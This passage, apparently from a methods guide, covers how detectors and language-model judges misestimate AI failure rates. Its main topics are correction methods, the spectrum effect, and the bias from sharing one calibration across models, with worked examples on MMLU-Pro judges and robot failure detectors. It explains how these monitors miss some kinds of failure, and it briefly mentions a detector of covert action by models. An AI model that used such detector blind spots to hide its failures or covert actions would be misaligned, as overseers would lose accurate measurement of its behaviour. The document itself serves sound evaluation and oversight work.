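Two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the detector. PPI++ does better than ignoring it, but labelling about 48 more runs would give the same improvement. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a reference label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score. At that ratio, running the judge on all 1,150 runs would cost as much as 72 labels, so the 48 extra labels would be cheaper. If an expert has to spend half an hour labelling each trace, the judge will probably be cheaper.

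Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan-Gladen beats labelling alone, assuming a large random calibration set and an unlimited number of test runs. If the detector is equally accurate on failed and harmless runs, the answer depends on that accuracy and on the failure rate:

| Accuracy on both kinds of run | Failure rates at which Rogan-Gladen does better |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17–83% |
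| 95% | 6–94% |
| 99% | 1–99% |

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model answers.

Reading runs at random becomes inefficient when failures are very rare, because 150 runs may contain one failure or none. A detector with a low false positive rate is then most useful for choosing which runs to read. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs as well gives an estimate of how many failures the detector missed.

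## Comparing several models with one detector

To correct a flag rate, an evaluator needs the detector's TPR and FPR on the model under test. Evaluators who compare several models sometimes measure these rates on one model and use them for all the others, which saves a lot of labelling. But the TPR depends on the model as well as the detector, because models fail in different ways and a detector catches some kinds of failure better than others.

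### Why the TPR differs between models

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, used pattern-matching rules to look for hallucinations (unsupported figures or claims) in summaries of financial texts. To test the rules, two annotators read the summaries that four versions of a language model wrote for 50 of the texts:

| Kind of hallucination | Example | Caught | TPR (95% interval) |
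|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 87 of 88 | 98.9% (94–100%) |
| A bare number | "3.3 billion" | 39 of 73 | 53.4% (42–64%) |
| Implicit: a claim about quantities without a number | "maintained stable debt levels" | 19 of 35 | 54.3% (38–70%) |

These rates cover only the cases where the annotators agreed. They disagreed most about implicit claims, so the detector may do worse on those than the table suggests.

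If a model makes only overt and implicit errors, the detector's TPR on that model is

**TPR = overt share × 98.9% + implicit share × 54.3%**

The detector would catch 94% of failures from a model whose failures are 90% overt, but only 63% from a model whose failures are 20% overt. If each model failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, the detector would catch 94 failures from the first and 63 from the second. An evaluator who counted flags would conclude that the second model fails a third less often, although the two models fail at the same rate.

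The FPR also depends on the model. Of the detector's 9 false alarms about implicit claims, 8 were in the original model's summaries, which repeated statements such as "remained stable" from the source. Across all 240 test texts, the detector flagged implicit claims in 17.9% of the original model's summaries but in only 3.8% of those from a version fine-tuned on financial writing. After inspecting a sample of the flagged summaries, Li and Liu estimated that the original model's true rate of implicit claims was near zero. The original model therefore probably makes implicit claims less often than the fine-tuned version, even though the detector flagged it more often.

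Language-model judges also catch some kinds of failure more often than others. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested jev, a model that returns a verdict with a probability instead of written text. It caught 79% of the answers that conflicted with a supplied source or went beyond it, 51% of the contradictions within documents, and 19% of the contradictions within step-by-step reasoning. Each kind of error came from different datasets, so some of the variation may be due to the texts rather than the kind of error.

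A detector sometimes catches fewer of one model's failures because of how that model operates. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested failure detectors on four models that control robot arms. One detector, STAC, compares a model's latest planned movements with those it planned earlier for the same moments. STAC caught 90% of the failures of a model called π0.5 on tabletop tasks. It caught only 6% on kitchen tasks, because π0.5 carried out each plan in full before making the next, so STAC had no overlapping plans to compare. On the same kitchen tasks, STAC caught 49–56% of the other three models' failures.

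A detector can also miss a model's behaviour because it is designed to detect a different form of that behaviour. For example, a detector of covert action missed the models that objected openly.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a test can seem better than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of patients. They thought a broader range might have prevented the early enthusiasm for two tests that later disappointed doctors. One of these tests measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a cancer marker in the blood.

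A test may detect advanced disease easily but miss mild cases, so its sensitivity is higher among very sick hospital patients than in a screening programme. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which a measure of diagnostic accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without symptoms.

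Doctors often call this spectrum bias, but *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* prefers "spectrum effect", because test performance really does vary between groups of patients. The sensitivity measured in one group can be correct for that group, and the mistake is to apply it to another. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the confusion to the usual definition of sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, because it doesn't specify which people. Similarly, "this detector has a TPR of 84%" is incomplete without the model and the tasks.

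When a diagnostic test's accuracy differs between groups, the practical advice in medicine is to report it separately for each group. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, the STARD initiative, which sets reporting standards for diagnostic studies, has endorsed this. For evaluators of language models, the obvious groups are the models, and then the kinds of failure within each model.

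### What pooling hides

Suppose an evaluator runs two models 200 times each. Model A fails in 100 runs, and the detector catches 90 of those failures. Model B fails in 10 runs, and the detector catches 2. The detector raises no false alarms.

| | Failures | Caught | TPR (95% interval) | Flag rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 90 | 90% (83–94%) | 45% | 50% |
| Model B | 10 | 2 | 20% (6–51%) | 1% | 5% |
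| Pooled | 110 | 92 | 84% (76–89%) | 23% | 27.5% |

The pooled TPR is 84% because A supplies 100 of the 110 failures. The mean of the two TPRs is 55%. Both figures are correct, but the pooled TPR weights each failure equally, while the mean weights each model equally.

The pooled TPR is the share of all failures in this collection that the detector caught. It is useful for monitoring both models together if the mixture of runs is expected to stay the same. If B handled nine in ten runs instead of half, 1,000 runs would contain 50 failures from A and 45 from B. The detector would catch 45 of A's failures and 9 of B's, so the pooled TPR would fall to 57% even though neither model nor the detector had changed.

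The mean TPR gives each model equal weight, regardless of how often the model fails. It might be a starting guess for the TPR on a new model if the tested models were numerous and typical. Two models are too few for that, so measured rates of 90% and 20% are not a good reason to expect 55% on a third.

Neither average helps someone decide whether to deploy B. The pooled interval of 76–89% contains neither model's measured TPR, and readers could trust it too much because it is narrow. B's flag rate is 1%, but its failure rate is 5%. Flag rates also exaggerate the difference between the models, because A is flagged 45 times as often as B but fails only 10 times as often.

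### One calibration set for every model

A pooled or borrowed TPR does more damage when an evaluator uses it to correct flag rates. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the evaluator can reuse one model's TPR and FPR for every other model only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Fiedler examined what happens when those rates differ.

Suppose the evaluator corrects model A's flag rate with the TPR and FPR from model B. Subtracting FPR<sub>B</sub> from A's flag rate, dividing by J<sub>B</sub> and comparing the result with A's true failure rate, π, gives the bias:

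**bias = [π × (TPR<sub>A</sub> − TPR<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − π) × (FPR<sub>A</sub> − FPR<sub>B</sub>)] ÷ J<sub>B</sub>**

Any mismatch between the models grows by a factor of 1/J. Suppose A fails in 10% of runs, both models have the same TPR, and A's FPR is three percentage points higher than B's. The estimate for A is then too high by 3 points if J is 0.9, 9 points if J is 0.3, and 27 points if J is 0.1. Labelling more of B's runs only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

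The estimated difference between the models is even simpler. Both corrections subtract the same FPR, which cancels out, leaving

**estimated difference = (flag rate of A − flag rate of B) ÷ J**

As long as J is positive, the corrected difference between two models has the same sign as the difference in their flag rates. If the flags rank the models in the wrong order, a shared correction keeps that order and makes the gap look larger. PPI++ doesn't solve the problem either. Fiedler proves that an unbiased version of it with shared calibration becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

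In simulations where the models' accuracies differed by five points, Fiedler varied the judge's J and the difference in J between the models. When that difference was only 0.05, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time even at moderate values of J, and the bias grew as J fell. When J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected flags. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time throughout.

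The simulations made things easy for the separate corrections, because the simulated data matched their assumptions. Real judges are messier.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, with two models of similar ability, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key gave each model's true failure rate.

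In the table below, a failure is a wrong answer to a biology question, and a flag is a rejection by the judge, Gemma 4 31B.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Judge's TPR | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| Judge's FPR | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| J | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Flag rate | 33.3% | 21.8% |
| Failure rate, corrected with Qwen's TPR and FPR | 58.3% | 36.6% |

Gemma 3 failed less often than Qwen, but the judge flagged Gemma 3 more often because it wrongly rejected a quarter of that model's correct answers. The shared correction assumes only 2.5% of correct answers are rejected, so it counts nearly all of these false alarms as failures. The correction divided the 11.5-point gap in flag rates by 0.53, which widened it to 21.8 points.

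The estimate for Gemma 3 was 35 points too high. By the bias formula, about 28 of those points come from using Qwen's rates. Qwen's own estimate was also about 8 points too high, even though it used labels from Qwen. The labels came from a random third of the questions and the test used the other two-thirds, so chance differences between the two sets probably explain much of the remaining error.

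Another judge, Mistral Large, also rejected 25.4% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. The same pattern with two different judges suggests that the cause was Gemma 3's written reasoning. For instance, Gemma 3 may often have reached the right answer without explaining why.

Fiedler compared several methods on biology and on mathematics, where the models were almost equally good. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimates of Gemma 3's failure rate minus Qwen's were as follows, in percentage points:

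| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | −4.8 | −0.3 |
| Uncorrected flags | +11.5 (6.3 to 16.5) | +3.8 (0.7 to 7.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | +21.8 (11.7 to 34.1) | +5.7 (1.0 to 10.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | +6.6 (−34.6 to 64.1) | +0.8 (−7.2 to 8.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −13.7 (−22.4 to −4.2) | +0.8 (−6.0 to 8.3) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | −13.3 (−18.5 to −8.2) | +0.4 (−3.7 to 4.4) |

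In biology, the uncorrected flags and the shared correction both give the wrong direction for the difference with high confidence. The separate Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this false confidence but is too imprecise to be useful. PPI++ gets the direction right but overestimates the difference, and with twice as many labels its interval excludes the true value. When J is low, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled answers, and the labelled questions seem to have suited Gemma 3 better by chance.

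The mathematics result is in some ways more worrying because there was less warning. J was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference between these values included zero. The shared correction still produced a clear advantage for Qwen where there was practically none, because even a small bias can make one of two nearly tied models look better.

A correct comparison doesn't prove that the judge works. On law questions, Mistral Large flagged 27.7% of Gemma 3's answers and 30.2% of Qwen's, a difference of 2.5 points. The models had actually failed on 66.6% and 69.2% of the questions, a difference of 2.6 points. The judge missed most of both models' failures, but its errors happened to almost cancel when the two rates were subtracted.

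### Labelling each model separately

The most direct remedy is to label some runs from every model. If 200 labelled runs are enough for one model, five models need 1,000, and each new model needs another 200. Shared calibration would need only the first 200.

But an evaluator may get more from the same number of labels by spreading them across the models. In Fiedler's comparison, the shared correction used labels from one model on all of the calibration questions. PPI++ with separate labels used the same number of labels, but covered both models on half of the questions. It did much better on both subjects, so an evaluator who can label 200 runs for a two-model comparison should probably label 100 from each model.

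Giving both models the same tasks also helps. Hard tasks tend to make both models fail, so comparing the models task by task removes some of that shared variation. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole tasks and keep both models' results for each task together.

Sharing one calibration across models is defensible if the judge's error rates are stable across them. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference between models with its interval. If the interval is far from zero, sharing isn't justified. If it includes zero, sharing might be justified, but the interval may include zero only because having few labels makes it wide. Once an evaluator has established that a judge's error rates are stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can reuse the calibration.

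Checking whether the detector's error rates are stable across models takes labelled runs, so sharing one detector saves less labelling. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% on one model and 5% on another. An evaluator would need about 580 labelled harmless runs from each model for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.6 and the failure rate is 10%, missing the difference would bias the estimated failure rate by 4.5 percentage points.

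Comparing J alone can also miss an important difference, because J combines the TPR and the FPR. Liu and colleagues found two judges with nearly identical balanced accuracy on the same texts, and so nearly the same J, about 0.65. One missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the other texts, while the other missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. If a single judge had the first pair of error rates on one model and the second pair on another, it would have almost the same J on both, but using one model's rates to estimate how often the other fails would give badly wrong results.

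Something similar happened with Mistral Large as the judge on engineering questions. It caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's. The interval for that difference excluded zero, although the interval for the difference in J included it. With the shared correction, Gemma 3 appeared to fail 20.8 points less often than Qwen, but the true difference was 1.2 points. Evaluators should therefore compare TPRs and FPRs separately, as well as J.

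### A robot study that lists its failures

Rao and colleagues published enough detail for readers to separate the failure rate from the detector's performance. They give the number of runs, successes and failures for each robot model, as well as each detector's TPR and the FPR it reached in practice. The robot models turn random noise into an action in several steps. The path from noise to action is nearly straight when the model's uncertainty about what to do is low, and it bends when that uncertainty is high. Rao and colleagues' own detector raises an alarm when the bending stays unusually high.

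The table gives the failures and this detector's TPR. The counts are rounded averages over five repeats.

| Model | Tabletop failures | TPR | Kitchen failures | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 58 of 1,936 (3%) | 85% | 190 of 836 (23%) | 49% |
| VLA-JEPA | 103 of 1,936 (5%) | 82% | 99 of 298 (33%) | 40% |
| SmolVLA | 139 of 737 (19%) | 87% | 259 of 737 (35%) | 77% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 231 of 738 (31%) | 53% | 119 of 298 (40%) | 55% |

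The researchers set the alarm threshold separately for each model, using 50 successful runs and aiming for an FPR of 10%. The resulting FPRs were all between 9.4% and 10.1%, but the TPRs ranged from 40% to 87%.

These figures imply that the detector flagged about 25% of SmolVLA's runs and 23% of GR00T's on the tabletop tasks. GR00T looks slightly better by flag rate, but the published failure counts show that it failed more often, in 31% of runs compared with SmolVLA's 19%. The researchers say GR00T was severely undertrained on these tasks, and they suspect this made its paths irregular and the bending less informative.

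The detector also misses mistakes that a model makes confidently. In one run, the robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one, and its paths showed no hesitation. The detector would therefore have a lower TPR on a model that fails mostly by misunderstanding instructions than on one that fails mostly by fumbling objects.

The published TPR for π0.5 on tabletop tasks is 85% with a standard deviation of two points. That spread comes from repeating the calibration on largely the same failures. The Wilson interval for catching 49 of 58 failures is much wider, from 73% to 92%.

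The reference labels come from the simulator, which checks only whether the robot completed the task. Some false alarms occurred when the robot got stuck or dropped an object and then recovered. Whether those alarms are mistakes depends on whether "failure" includes temporary problems or only unfinished tasks. In a few other runs, the robot finished the task but the simulator didn't register it.

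### A table for each model

A report that compares models needs to give the counts for each one. The example below adds two models to the comparison of models A and B. Each model had 240 attempted runs, and people read every complete run in which the model met the condition under test. The rates use only these runs, and the ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
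|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Exposed runs | 210 | 208 | 204 | 12 |
| Censored runs among those exposed | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Complete exposed runs | 200 | 200 | 200 | 12 |
| Failures by reference label | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged failures | 90 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged non-failures | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Flag rate | 45% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure rate | 50% (43–57%) | 5% (3–9%) | 0% (0–2%) | 0% (0–24%) |
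| TPR | 90% (83–94%) | 20% (6–51%) | undefined | undefined |
| FPR | 0% (0–4%) | 0% (0–2%) | 1% (0.3–4%) | 0% (0–24%) |

Models B and C have the same flag rate, two flags each in 200 runs. The reference labels show ten failures for B, so the detector missed eight. They show none for C, so both of its flags are false alarms. A developer should repair or replace the detector before relying on it for B. C's low flag rate reflects good behaviour in these tests, but the detector's ability to catch C's failures remains unknown.

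Model D has no flags, so its flag rate is the lowest of the four, but it met the condition in only 12 runs. Its failure rate when exposed could therefore be as high as 24%. The evaluator needs to find out why D so rarely met the condition, and then test it in more runs where it does.

The censored runs matter most for B. If all eight would have failed, B's failure rate would be 18 out of 208, or 8.7%, instead of 5%. If evaluators read only a sample of the unflagged runs, the table should also give the sample's size.
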